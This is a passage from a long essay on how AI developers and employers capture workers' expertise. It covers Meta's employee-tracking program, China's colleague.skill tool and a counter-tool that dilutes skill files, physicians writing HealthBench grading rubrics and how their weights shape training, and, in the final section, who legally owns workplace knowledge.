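Workers seem to see it as a loss too. Cullen and colleagues showed 1,039 American workers videos about workplace AI, only some of which mentioned that employers can train such systems on records of their staff. Among workers who had useful information in private messages or AI prompts, those who had heard this were about 6 percent less willing to share it with their employer. The effect is modest, and it is based on what workers said they would do.

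Braverman argued that knowledge gives workers power only while managers need them for it. By that test, the best agents did lose something when the assistant spread their methods, because their skills became less scarce. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* uses "capture" to mean the company's control of the copy, which is fair. Applying the word to the skill itself would be misleading, because it could suggest that the remedy is to give workers back a skill they still have.

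### Provenance, extraction and an exit procedure

*Expertise capture in workplace AI* proposes three remedies. The first is that whenever the system stores or transforms a contribution, it should record the contribution's provenance: who made it, where it is, where it came from, its purpose, how confidential it is, what the system did to it and which later systems use it. For the hardship correction, this record would connect the log entry to the exemplar, the pair, the adapter and the next assistant. Without it, protections on the original don't carry over to what is made from it. For example, a rule that deletes logs after ninety days doesn't affect a model that engineers tuned on them in the second week.

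MYCIN's team kept a simpler record of who wrote each rule. A support company would have to record who contributed each of millions of small acts, and managers could use that record against the workers it is meant to protect. They could see whose judgment the system had already absorbed and take that into account when deciding whom to lay off. A workable version would need limits on who may consult the record and for what purpose, which the paper leaves to contracts and workplace policy.

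The second remedy is extraction, which lets a departing worker take general knowledge of the craft but not information that belongs to the company or its clients. The paper suggests that the system split each memory as it writes it, separating the general lesson from the customer's name, debts and other details of the case. A lesson might be that a customer who has lost income should hear about payment plans before late fees. The worker could then export the lesson, perhaps to a store that she controls or governs jointly with the employer. Software can flag names and sensitive figures, but a person still has to decide whether a sentence states a general skill or a company procedure, and nobody yet knows how reliably this can be done. The AI supplier may also control the formats, which would prevent even a willing employer from exporting much.

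The third is an exit procedure that the company can carry out. The company first lists everything the provenance record connects to the worker. It then exports, redacts or deletes each readable item as the parties have agreed, deletes adapters where appropriate, and records whatever it cannot remove from the weights. Someone checks the result against the list and scans the exported files for client information. This also protects employers, since a company without such records cannot show that client data stayed behind. Existing workplace platforms offer only parts of all this.

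These measures make it possible to carry out an agreement, but the parties still have to decide its terms. Because the measures work far better on files than on weights, the parties can usefully negotiate, before any training begins, whether workers' corrections will be stored as files or used to train a model. A company could agree to keep its agents' corrections as exemplars and not tune models on them. It might give up some performance, but it could still find and withdraw each correction, and it could change its own policy without retraining a model.

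## Employees recorded at Meta and turned into skill files in China

The support company trained its assistant on chats it already stored. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would record its employees' computer use to train AI. In China, meanwhile, companies were asking workers to write down their methods in files for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. An engineer there released a tool that could write such a file from a colleague's old messages.

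### What Meta recorded and why

Meta's program, the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), would run software on US employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional screenshots. *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report on the internal memos carried by Khaleej Times, quotes one memo as saying that employees could help the models improve "simply by doing their daily work."

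Meta's stated reason was that its models struggled with ordinary operations such as choosing from a drop-down menu or using keyboard shortcuts. This is technically plausible. The web is full of finished documents, but people rarely publish the clicks that produced them. An agent that operates a computer receives an image of the screen and has to choose the next action. Developers can train it by imitation, using a record that pairs each screen with what a person did next. They adjust the model's weights, θ, to make this total as small as possible:

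−Σ log p_θ(aₜ | sₜ, g)

Here g is the task, sₜ is the screen at step t, aₜ is what the person did, and p_θ is the probability the model gives to that action. In an expense claim, for example, one step might pair a picture of a blank form with a click on the "category" menu, and the next a picture of the open menu with a click on "travel." Even rare errors add up over a long task, and an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time but can't recover from a mistake will finish a 50-step task only about 60 percent of the time.

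Meta's program recorded keystrokes, which include whatever employees write, so it could capture more of their expertise than a record of how they open menus. In a separate memo that week, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, described a future in which agents do most of the work while employees direct and review them. He wanted the agents to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene." An engineer who stops an agent from shipping a faulty change is exercising the judgment that human oversight depends on, and under Bosworth's plan, that intervention would also help train the next agent. He did not say how Meta would do this, but a spokesperson, Andy Stone, acknowledged that MCI data would be among the inputs.

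### No way to opt out

Employees immediately asked how to decline. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Bosworth told them they could not opt out on a company laptop. He told employees worried about Gmail, which the software could record, that it might be best not to check personal email at work. Platformer adds that privacy law and worker protections kept Meta from using the program in Europe.

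Meta promised to use the data only to train models, not to assess employees' performance. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that no humans were reviewing the data and that content was "sort of stripped out as much as is possible," DIGIT reported. He also defended the program by saying that models learn best when they "watch very smart people work," according to Ynetnews' *Meta’s AI employee surveillance backfires, exposing workers’ sensitive data*. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if the software removed most of the content, the models would have learned how employees use menus but little about their expertise.

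Meta planned to start laying off 10 percent of its workforce on May 20, and some employees feared that they were training their replacements. They started a petition against the program and handed out flyers at several American offices. Meta had already said that nobody could refuse, but the software still asked for consent. Some employees kept ignoring the request, and others found ways to turn the software off in their device settings, according to heise online's *After protests*.

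In early June, after more than 1,500 employees had signed the petition, Meta made some concessions. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* describes a memo that let employees request an exemption or pause tracking for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. An employee could pause tracking before opening a medical bill, but couldn't anticipate an unexpected private message. The organizers kept demanding that Meta scrap the program, and the petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures.

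### The leak and the suspension

A security problem that gave people across the company access to the recorded data came to light on June 18. Meta vice president Stephane Kasriel confirmed the date and said the first attempt to fix the problem had failed, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* (2026). WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that an internal notice put the exposure at 45,000 database tables. Quartz (2026) reported that the tables held private conversations and performance-related data, and that one employee also described personal tax and medical records.

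Meta then paused the program. It said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, which is weaker than saying that nobody did. Bosworth admitted that the company had not carried out the program as its privacy review required. Meta may well have kept its promise not to use the recordings to assess anyone, but the software still collected performance data that happened to be on a manager's screen.

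It is also unclear how well Meta kept the program out of Europe. TNW's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reported that MCI was collecting substantially more data on European employees than the company had acknowledged. This could happen if, for example, a recording of an American employee's screen also showed messages from a colleague in Dublin.

The program was still suspended in mid-September, and Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the company had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any model on it. Suspending the program would not remove what a model had already learned, though Meta could still delete the recordings if it had not trained on them. Employees have no way to find out whether it had, even through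 their petition.

### How colleague.skill turns messages into a file

The Chinese project colleague.skill began as something close to parody. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built it on a whim in under four hours and released it on March 30, 2026. His description offered to help when a colleague quits and leaves "a mountain of unmaintained docs," and promised the former colleague a kind of "cyber-immortality." Jiang reports in *Colleague Skill* that Zhou wanted to save people from repetitive work, and that the project spread as a meme among young Chinese workers who were already worried about their jobs. Some joked that certain colleagues would only make the AI worse.

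It soon became serious software. As Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, a user names a colleague and supplies material such as chat logs, emails, design documents, code-review comments and screenshots. The software can also import messages directly from workplace services such as Feishu, DingTalk and Slack. A language model then goes through the material twice, once for how the colleague works and once for how they talk and deal with people.

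The first pass produces a file called work.md, which lists the colleague's procedures, standards and rules of thumb. The second produces persona.md, which covers tone, habits and limits. The software combines them into a skill file. The agent first reads only a short description of the skill file and opens the rest when a task seems to require it. A user can also load only the work half, which is usually sensible for a code review.

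Suppose an engineer has repeatedly commented on colleagues' code over two years, telling them not to make HTTP calls inside transactions. The first pass might combine these comments into one rule under the heading "Database changes." When a new colleague asks an agent to review code that contains such a call, the agent loads the file and flags the call. The engineer was never interviewed and may not know that the file exists.

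Corrections are simple too. A user can type that "she would push back here," and the software records the situation, the wrong response and the right one. If the mistake is about the work itself, the software rewrites the relevant section. It saves the old version each time, so the user can undo the change. Editing is far easier than it was with MYCIN, but knowing whether an edit is right is no easier. Anyone with access to the file can correct it, including people who never understood why she pushed back. Zhou and colleagues warn that corrections can build in an editor's bias or make a disputed point look settled.

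They also say that deployment requires workers' explicit participation and that use should not be mandatory. The software cannot enforce this because it cannot verify that the colleague whose chats it reads has agreed.

### Why employers want such files

A gaming company in Shandong province used a departed human-resources worker's chat logs and documents to build an AI version of the worker. It answers routine questions, drafts meeting invitations and makes spreadsheets. The worker had agreed and found the idea "kind of fun," according to City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026). A colleague called it "a bit dumb" and said it could follow only simple instructions.

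At the Chinese search company Baidu, a bot version of one engineer existed before the engineer left. This timing helps accuracy because the engineer can still point out the bot's mistakes, as Digital's experts did for XCON. It is also more awkward for the worker, since every correction improves a possible replacement.

Employers mainly want work to continue after employees leave. Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) describes companies that, for this reason, ask workers to turn their intuition and experience into instructions for AI. It adds that training one's own AI replacement has become an unstated part of many jobs. Xu Kejia, a student who interned at a large Chinese technology company, was hired to write animation scripts but found that her real task was teaching an AI to write them with a human feel, which was often slower than writing them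 herself.

The case for continuity is strong, and colleagues benefit as well as managers. When someone leaves without notes, colleagues may spend weeks working out why a payment system restarts every Sunday or which supplier needs a phone call before an invoice, even though a page of text could have answered these questions. A readable file could also spare the former employee from messages asking for help. But these reasons support a file about the job more than a copy of the person, because a successor needs to know about the supplier and rarely needs an agent that imitates the former employee's sense of humor.

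### A tool for writing worse advice

Other programmers built tools to resist this. kokimemo, the pseudonymous maker of one, claims in *Anti-distill Skill* that all major technology companies now require employees to contribute skill files. That is probably an exaggeration, but the tool works wherever a company does require them. The worker gives it a finished skill file, and an AI model judges how easily someone could use each section to replace the worker. It then rewrites the valuable parts as professional-sounding generalities. The worker submits the weakened version and keeps the original as a private backup. The tool has three settings, which keep roughly 80, 60 or 40 percent of the core content. The mildest is for companies that read the files carefully, and the strongest is for those that only check whether employees submitted one.

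One example in Open Skill Index's *anti-distill-skill-sanitizer* replaces the rule "Never put HTTP calls inside transactions" with the advice that "transaction boundary design should be reasonable." The replacement is so general that nobody could disagree with it or use it to reject a piece of code.

The original prevents a specific failure. A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. While it is open, it occupies one of a limited number of database connections and often locks the records it is changing. An HTTP call sends a request to another computer, which may take several seconds to answer. If a program makes the call during a transaction, the connection stays occupied and any locks stay in place until the answer arrives.

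A shop's website with 20 database connections can complete up to 2,000 transactions a second if each lasts a hundredth of a second. If each transaction also waits two seconds for a bank to answer, the limit falls to about ten a second, and the site freezes even for customers who have nothing to do with that bank. Also, if the program asks the bank to charge a card and the transaction then fails, the database undoes its own changes but the card stays charged.

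A reviewer who has only the vague rule must already know to look for the call and tell the author to move it outside the transaction. The precise rule includes those instructions but leaves out the reason for them, much as MYCIN's rule about tetracycline did, so a reader may not know when an exception would be safe.

Still, the company may lose less than the tool's users hope. The rule about transactions is common advice among programmers, and a capable AI model has probably learned it from public text. Another example is harder to replace. It says that every key in Redis, a fast store for temporary data, must have an expiry time, and that the team rejects any change that lacks one. The diluted version says only that caching should follow team conventions. A model may have learned that expiry times are good practice, but the most valuable part of the original sentence was the team's own standard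 of immediately rejecting changes without them, which a model can't have learned from public text.

This is knowledge withholding, like the agreement among Midvale's machinists to hide how fast a lathe could cut. The machinists had to trust one another, but a single worker can run this tool in seconds. Using it also harms other workers, because the next engineer to load the file gets the useless version too. The tool doesn't work against an employer that has the original review comments, since colleague.skill could recover the precise rule from them.

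### Whether skill files improve an agent's work

Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their files reproduce a person faithfully or improve anyone's work. They leave testing both to future studies, such as one that checks whether a colleague's file catches the same code problems the colleague would.

Kassis (2026) comes closest to such a test in *MIMEO*, but with public figures instead of coworkers. MIMEO is a tool that gathers a well-known expert's essays, talks and interviews, checks longer quotations against the sources and writes a skill file. Kassis gave an AI agent files on four experts and compared it with the same agent given no file, a one-line instruction to act as the expert, or a profile that a model had written from memory.

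The files clearly helped the agent recall obscure things the experts had said. With MIMEO's files, it answered all 20 of the hardest questions, while no version working from memory answered more than ten. Kassis wrote the questions from the same material that went into the files, which makes the perfect score less impressive. A simple keyword search of that material answered 15 to 17, and the sample was too small to show that the files were better. A company might get most of the benefit by making its old documents easy to search.

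The tests could not show whether a file improves the agent's judgment, because the agent already did so well that there was almost no room for a file to help. Kassis planted problems in four engineering tasks, and the agent found 94 to 97 percent of them in every condition, including with no file. In 16 new situations that called for applying the experts' principles, it again scored 94 percent or higher in every condition. In a separate check, the agent could choose whether to open the file, and it did so in only 5 of 16 runs.

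Kassis also tested files without sources. Agents given a one-line instruction or a profile written from memory named the wrong position on one to four of 20 questions about the experts' obscure views, while the agent with no file never did. A profile written from hazy memory can make an agent confidently wrong about what a colleague thought.

Kassis cites another evaluation of skill files that found a large gain on tasks a computer can check automatically, and others that found almost no effect on real software problems. A coworker's file could still produce a much larger gain if it contains facts that no model could have learned from the public web, such as which customers have special contracts. There is good evidence that skill files can supply missing facts, but nobody has yet shown that they transfer an expert's sense of which facts matter.

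### What workers agreed to share

*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* tested what workers do when they are free to refuse. Its researchers recruited 61 full-time professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management and gave each a realistic task from their field. Human-resources staff, for example, handled an employee's private complaint about a manager, which the employee did not want filed. Participants produced a piece of work, explained their reasoning and talked with simulated coworkers. A language model then drafted a skill file from this material, which participants could read and correct.

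The researchers told some participants that other professionals would reuse the material and told the rest that AI systems would. In the first group, 96.8 percent agreed, compared with 76.7 percent in the second. The sample was small, so these percentages represent about one refusal in the first group and seven in the second. The survey by Cullen and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but the size of the gap could easily change in a larger study.

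Most people in both groups agreed to AI reuse, so the result does not show that workers generally object to AI learning from them. Those who agreed were less willing to release their conversations than their finished work or written reasoning, because conversations held sensitive information and were easy to misread out of context. This matters for colleague.skill, which relies heavily on chats.

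Participants who considered sharing with people wrote mostly about helping others, while those who considered sharing with AI wrote more about losing control of their knowledge and being replaced. They said that consent, credit and a continuing say over how the material was used would make them more willing to share. Some preferred to stay anonymous, so a company that put every contributor's name on a file would please some workers and put others off.

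The experiment had no boss and no real repository, and participants could refuse without consequences. An employee who fears a layoff might agree to things these participants turned down, or agree and then submit a diluted file. At Meta, nobody could refuse until the company began granting exemptions in June.

### Reading a file and reading a recording

A worker who is shown a skill file can find and correct a wrong sentence. The engineer in the example could add that one internal service is fast enough to call inside a transaction, or delete a remark about a difficult customer. A recording of her week might contain hundreds of thousands of clicks and keystrokes. She could watch some of it, but she could not tell which habits a model would pick up from it, and no single click is a rule she could correct. Once the company has trained a model on the recording, her influence is in the model's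 parameters, where neither she nor her employer can look it up.

Like GE's tapes, recordings also capture habits that workers have never noticed, such as always opening the error log before the code. This makes recordings more valuable to a developer than written files, and makes it harder for workers to withhold what they know. An engineer can easily leave a rule out of a file, but she would have to work differently all day to keep a habit out of a recording.

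Being able to read a skill file doesn't give a worker control over it. The World of Chinese (2026) cites Chen Tianhao, a public policy professor at Tsinghua University, who thinks tacit knowledge should in principle belong to workers. In practice, the company usually stores the file, decides which agents load it, and can edit it after the worker it describes has left. A worker also can't correct a file that colleagues made about her without her knowledge.

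Companies could combine the two methods by having software draft a skill file from a short recording, made with the worker's agreement, and letting the worker correct the draft before the company deletes the recording. The 61 professionals did something similar when they reviewed the files drawn from their own tasks and conversations. The company would capture fewer of the unspoken habits that make recordings useful. Correcting the drafts would also take time, which employers would have to treat as part of the job if they wanted workers to check the files carefully.

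## Professionals paid to write the standards AI is graded by

Meta recorded employees who at first could not refuse, but AI developers also buy expertise from people who apply to sell it, usually through companies that hire doctors, lawyers, bankers and engineers by the hour. These professionals write tasks and model answers, and many now write rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. Another AI model often does the scoring. Unlike a recording of someone's work, a rubric states what counts as doing it well. Mercor, one of the largest of these companies, tells designers in a listing called *Rubrics Writer / Auditor* that "your standards and expertise become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against."

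### Pay, secrecy and lawsuits

Mercor claimed on its website that it paid an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total, Fortune (2026) reported in January. By August it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 a day for each contractor, or roughly an hour and a half of work at the January rate, so most contractors either work short hours or earn well below the advertised average.

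Pay rates vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Fortune found offers as low as $10 for bilingual experts. One listing offered financial advisers $90 to $150 for work that includes auditing how a model builds a portfolio and plans retirement withdrawals, according to InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026).

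Mercor has large rivals. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), investors valued Surge AI at $25 billion in 2025, and Meta put more than $14 billion into Scale AI the same year. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) says the demand exists because developers have already collected most of the open internet and now need expertise that nobody put online.

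Most of these professionals are independent contractors with no guaranteed hours. Futurism reports that Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, and that it once dismissed thousands of workers, then rehired them for a similar project at considerably lower pay. Data companies usually refer to the AI developer only as "the client" and forbid contractors to describe their work except in general terms. A lawyer who has written a hundred rubrics therefore cannot show them to a future employer or ask a colleague whether they are right. Contractors who don't know which company bought a rubric also have no practical way to track it afterward or revise it.

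The data companies also guard this business from one another. Scale AI sued Mercor in September 2025, accusing a former employee of stealing documents. A Mercor co-founder replied that the company had never accessed them, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). Contractors have sued Mercor as well. Bindley (2026), in The Wall Street Journal, counted at least seven class actions in the weeks after a data breach. Another proposed class action, filed in Texas in May 2026, accuses Mercor of misclassifying its workers. Mercor wants a private arbitrator to hear that case instead of a judge, Morse (2026) reports in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*.

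Contractors disagree about how much of their skill the models learn. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who trained models in Portuguese and creative writing, found that after about a week she no longer needed to correct the model. She has since moved to a sales job. Sara Kubik, a lawyer, said the work "taught me the limitations of AI."

### How a doctor's opinion becomes a training signal

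Suppose a physician writes a task in which a parent asks about a two-year-old who has had a fever since yesterday but is still drinking and playing. She has a sense of what a good reply would be, and now has to break it into items that a grader can mark as met or not met. In OpenAI's medical rubrics, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each item has a criterion and a number of points, which can be negative. An invented rubric of this kind, with the verdicts on two answers, might look like this:

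| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that call for urgent care | +8 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to keep the child comfortable and drinking | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Advises having a doctor see the child within a day | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Gives a dose of medicine without asking the child's weight | −6 | Not met | Not met |

The grader, another AI model, reads the question and the answer and returns a verdict on each criterion. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models handle health questions, turns the verdicts into a score by dividing the points earned by the most that an answer could earn:

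score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

Answer A earns 13 of 16 points, a score of 0.81, and B earns 11, or 0.69. If A had also given a dose without asking the child's weight, it would have lost six points and fallen to 0.44.

Now suppose a reviewer raises the doctor's visit from 3 points to 7, which makes the maximum 20. A still earns 13 points, so its score drops to 0.65, while B earns 15 and rises to 0.75. B now wins, even though the answers and the grader's verdicts are the same. B wins whenever the visit is worth more than the 5 points for advice on comfort. A doctor who thinks a playful child can safely stay home might choose 3, and one who has seen a mild fever turn out to be meningitis might choose 7. Like MYCIN's certainty factors, the number reflects a judgment about how much risk to accept.

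Developers can use such scores just to compare models, or they can train on them, as in the rubric-based rewards of *Health-SCORE* (2026). In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to the same question and the grader scores them all. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and the others less likely. In a simple version, the update is

θ_new = θ_old + η Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇log p_θ(aᵢ)

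Here θ and η are again the model's weights and the step size, rᵢ is the score of answer aᵢ, r̄ is the average score, and p_θ(aᵢ) is the probability of the model writing aᵢ. Under the original rubric, A scores 0.06 above the average of the two answers and B scores 0.06 below it, so the update favors replies like A. With 7 points for the visit, A scores 0.05 below the average, so the same two answers produce an update that favors replies like B. If many rubrics favored a visit in this way, the model would advise more parents to go to a clinic.

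A rubric covers only what its author thought of. If answer A also warned the parent about a vaccine recall that never happened, it would still score 0.81, because no criterion mentions recalls. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) treats such invented claims, known as hallucinations, as a blind spot in medical evaluation.

### How often doctors agree

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to TechRound, the company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 realistic conversations, with 48,562 criteria for grading responses. Each criterion could add up to 10 points or carry a penalty. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the grading, and The Decoder reported that its grades matched doctors' grades about as well as doctors' grades matched one another.

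This is less reassuring than it sounds, because doctors often disagree about whether an answer meets a written criterion. Researchers measure agreement with a balanced F1 score, which weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. Identical verdicts score 1, and coin tosses score about 0.5. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated OpenAI's check on a sample of responses and got 0.707 for GPT-4.1, close to the 0.709 OpenAI reported. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, puts the doctors' agreement with one another at 0.728 on 52 of the original cases.

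The Japanese project also had two physicians judge the same 911 items, and their agreement reached 0.756. After correcting for chance, they were only about halfway to perfect agreement. Over 78 cases, their scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235, almost twice the gap between answers A and B under the original rubric. Two competent doctors could therefore apply the same rubric to the fever question and prefer different answers, even if they agreed on how many points each item was worth.

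OpenAI also measured agreement only on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations. Most of the benchmark's criteria apply to a single conversation, including 85 percent of those that *Does the Citation Matter?* used. Each of these can depend heavily on the views of the doctor who wrote it.

In April 2026 OpenAI released a harder successor based on doctors' own conversations with ChatGPT. For *HealthBench Professional*, Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) had three or more physicians write the rubric for each example and settle disagreements over it. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the benchmark, reports 190 physicians and 525 tasks chosen from 15,079 candidates. More reviewers should catch more mistakes, but once they settle a dispute, the rubric shows only the final criterion and its points, so a reader can't tell whether the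 doctors agreed from the start or one of them gave way.

OpenAI also had specialists answer every task, with unlimited time and web access but no AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that they scored 43.7 out of 100, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. The gap was widest in writing and documentation, where the AI scored 64.1 and the doctors 32.1, and narrower in consultations, where the scores were 51.0 and 42.7. It seems odd that specialists earned fewer than half the points on rubrics written by other doctors. This may be partly because rubrics reward completeness, and a specialist leaves out what a colleague would take for granted.

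This cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a separate comparison in which a panel of physicians rated a newer model's answers above those of other physicians for accuracy and communication as well as completeness. OpenAI ran both comparisons, but they suggest its models write better answers to many medical questions than doctors do.

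### Judging whole pieces of work

GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark, covers 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. Each expert turned real work into a request and a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a legal document, and human reviewers then checked each task at least three times.

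For the main results on a public set of 220 tasks, experts from the same occupation compared and ranked unlabeled work by people and by models, rather than adding up points on a rubric. Each comparison took more than an hour. With this method, an expert can decide that one serious mistake outweighs ten good features, and different experts can weigh accuracy against layout differently.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues recorded each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's product, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂, agreement is the average of

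1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time by this measure, compared with the 50 percent expected from random grading. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time. It agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favor their own answers. OpenAI still recommends human graders.

GDPval leaves out tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, and its experts wrote into each request most of the context that an employee would normally have to find. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the requests to less than half their length, which left the model to work out where the data was and how to approach the problem. Newer benchmarks test more of this. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives agents messy tax records and incomplete instructions. In one case, a homeowner who moved out in August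 2024 asks whether to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly replied that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but did not warn her that she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027. She had not asked about the deadline, and whoever wrote the test had to decide that a good adviser would mention it anyway.

Somebody also has to decide which work to test. OpenAI started with the sectors that contribute most to the US economy and picked well-paid occupations done mostly on computers. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue against choosing by share of the economy. They test fields where they expect AI to earn the most, including chip design and trading, and leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 percent on their benchmark. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 208 of 923 American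 occupations as meaningfully covered by benchmarks, and only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

### Who decides what good work is

OpenAI writes that its physicians help "define what 'good' looks like," which is accurate because they share the job with OpenAI. The physicians write criteria, review one another's work and settle disputes, while OpenAI recruits them, chooses the cases and the grader, and sets the rules that turn verdicts into scores.

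The choice of reviewers matters too. For GDPval, OpenAI's researchers first read all the tasks and promoted the experts whose work they rated highly. The best of these became lead reviewers, who helped select others. This is a sensible way to maintain quality, but an expert with an unusual, defensible view of the job may not advance. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, acknowledged the problem in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. Asked how to recognize a great poet, he said that some consensus among exceptional people is desirable, but probably not too much.

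Scoring rules can affect a model's score as much as the points doctors assign to each criterion. HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000, so that models can't raise their scores by writing at length. This is reasonable, but about 400 extra characters could lower a model's score by as much as the gap between the basic version of GPT-5.4 (48.1) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (47.0). The choice of grader also affects scores. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared its own grader with GPT-5.1 on 11 models and found that GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for every model.

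*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for weighting one criterion above another and does not formally link its criteria to medical evidence. *GAPS* generates its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. That would let a reader check whether a published recommendation supports the 7 points for a doctor's visit.

Some benchmark makers also have conflicts of interest. OpenAI built HealthBench Professional and then announced that its own product had scored highest. But it deliberately included more cases that were hard for its own recent models, which probably lowered their scores relative to those of rivals. Mercor has sold training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it also ranks AI models in its *APEX Benchmarks*, on tasks written with its own experts. Its income depends on customers who want their models to improve on a test that Mercor controls.

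### The comparison with professional bodies

Professional bodies also let a small group of experts set standards for everyone else, but they usually do it more openly. Groups that write clinical guidelines usually name the members of the panel, disclose their financial interests and rate the evidence for each recommendation. Many publish drafts before they decide. The US Preventive Services Task Force, for example, invites public comment on its draft recommendations. A pediatrician who thinks a recommendation on fever is too cautious knows whom to write to and what evidence to send. The council that Commons and Harriman proposed for labor law would have worked in a similar way. By contrast, an AI developer normally doesn't have to tell anyone when it changes a rubric for its own training.

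These bodies are also accountable. Members can vote out an association's leaders, and patients can complain to a licensing board about a doctor who falls below accepted practice. If a model gives thousands of parents poor advice because a grading criterion was badly weighted, the contractor who wrote the criterion may not know that her work was involved. The developer may face lawsuits or lose customers, but neither reliably helps anyone identify the weight that caused the problem.

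Professional committees can take years to agree on a standard, and they sometimes protect their members' incomes or exclude competitors. A guideline on childhood fever seldom covers how to explain the illness to a frightened parent, but a rubric can. OpenAI's doctors come from far more countries than the members of most national bodies. Some tasks have no profession to consult. OpenAI's *LifeVal*, published in November 2026, for example, measures how well AI helps people find childcare or deal with government paperwork.

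Developers could combine the two approaches by still writing rubrics quickly, but publishing each point with the reasons for it and the extent of disagreement, and letting medical societies contest it. HealthBench already records many individual doctors' verdicts, which are part of what this would require.

### The case for paying experts

Rubric writers may well have more say than the other workers whose know-how AI systems have absorbed. A doctor who joins a rubric project knows she is helping to shape a model, gets paid for it and can turn the work down. She can also state what she wants an answer to contain. During GDPval's reviews, experts could treat a model's comments on their tasks as suggestions, and they kept final responsibility for accuracy. By contrast, the support agents whose chats trained an assistant did not write its standard, and Meta's employees could not choose which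 habits a model would learn from their screens.

Publishing a benchmark also gives outsiders some influence. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Shah, a researcher who works on the MedHELM medical benchmarks, praised HealthBench for its physician-written criteria and their open release. Several of the criticisms above depended on that release, because researchers needed the files to check the grader and question the weights. Anyone who dislikes the penalty for long answers in HealthBench Professional can also recalculate the scores without it. Nobody outside Meta could examine its recordings in this way.

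These advantages apply unevenly. Published benchmarks are open to criticism, but the rubrics that data companies sell for training mostly stay confidential. Consent also means less when a contractor has lost other work and takes whatever project is available. Even a well-paid specialist bargains alone. She can refuse to give the doctor's visit 7 points, but the developer can change the number after she delivers the rubric, and she may never find out.

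## Who owns captured expertise: law, the Hollywood agreements and worker ownership

A contractor who writes a rubric knows she is selling it, but most employees never choose whether to sell their work, because the law settles who owns it before they start. In the United States, copyright law treats the employer as the author of whatever employees write as part of their jobs. Inventors initially own their patents, but technical employees usually sign contracts that assign future inventions to the company. Employers can also protect facts or methods as trade secrets if they are valuable because competitors don't know them and the company takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential.

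### What a worker may take to the next job

Workers keep their general skill, knowledge and experience, even if they gained it all at an employer's expense. A support agent who moves to a competitor may not take a list of customers whose contracts are about to expire, but she may keep her habit of asking several questions before she suggests a fix, and the competitor may hire her for it.

Judges draw this line case by case, and whether knowledge is written down or memorized does not alone decide who owns it. In 1999, for example, Washington State's supreme court held that a client list could be a trade secret even if former employees of an insurance agency had memorized it. Likewise, a company still owns its secret recipe after a cook learns it by heart. But it does not gain ownership of the cook's sense of when a sauce is ready just because a manager wrote it down.

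The general-skill rule protects workers from former employers who want to stop them from working. It doesn't give workers anything to sell, and it doesn't prevent an employer from keeping a copy of the same skill. For most of the rule's history these limits hardly mattered, because employers had no good way to copy a worker's skill.

### How the law moved toward employers

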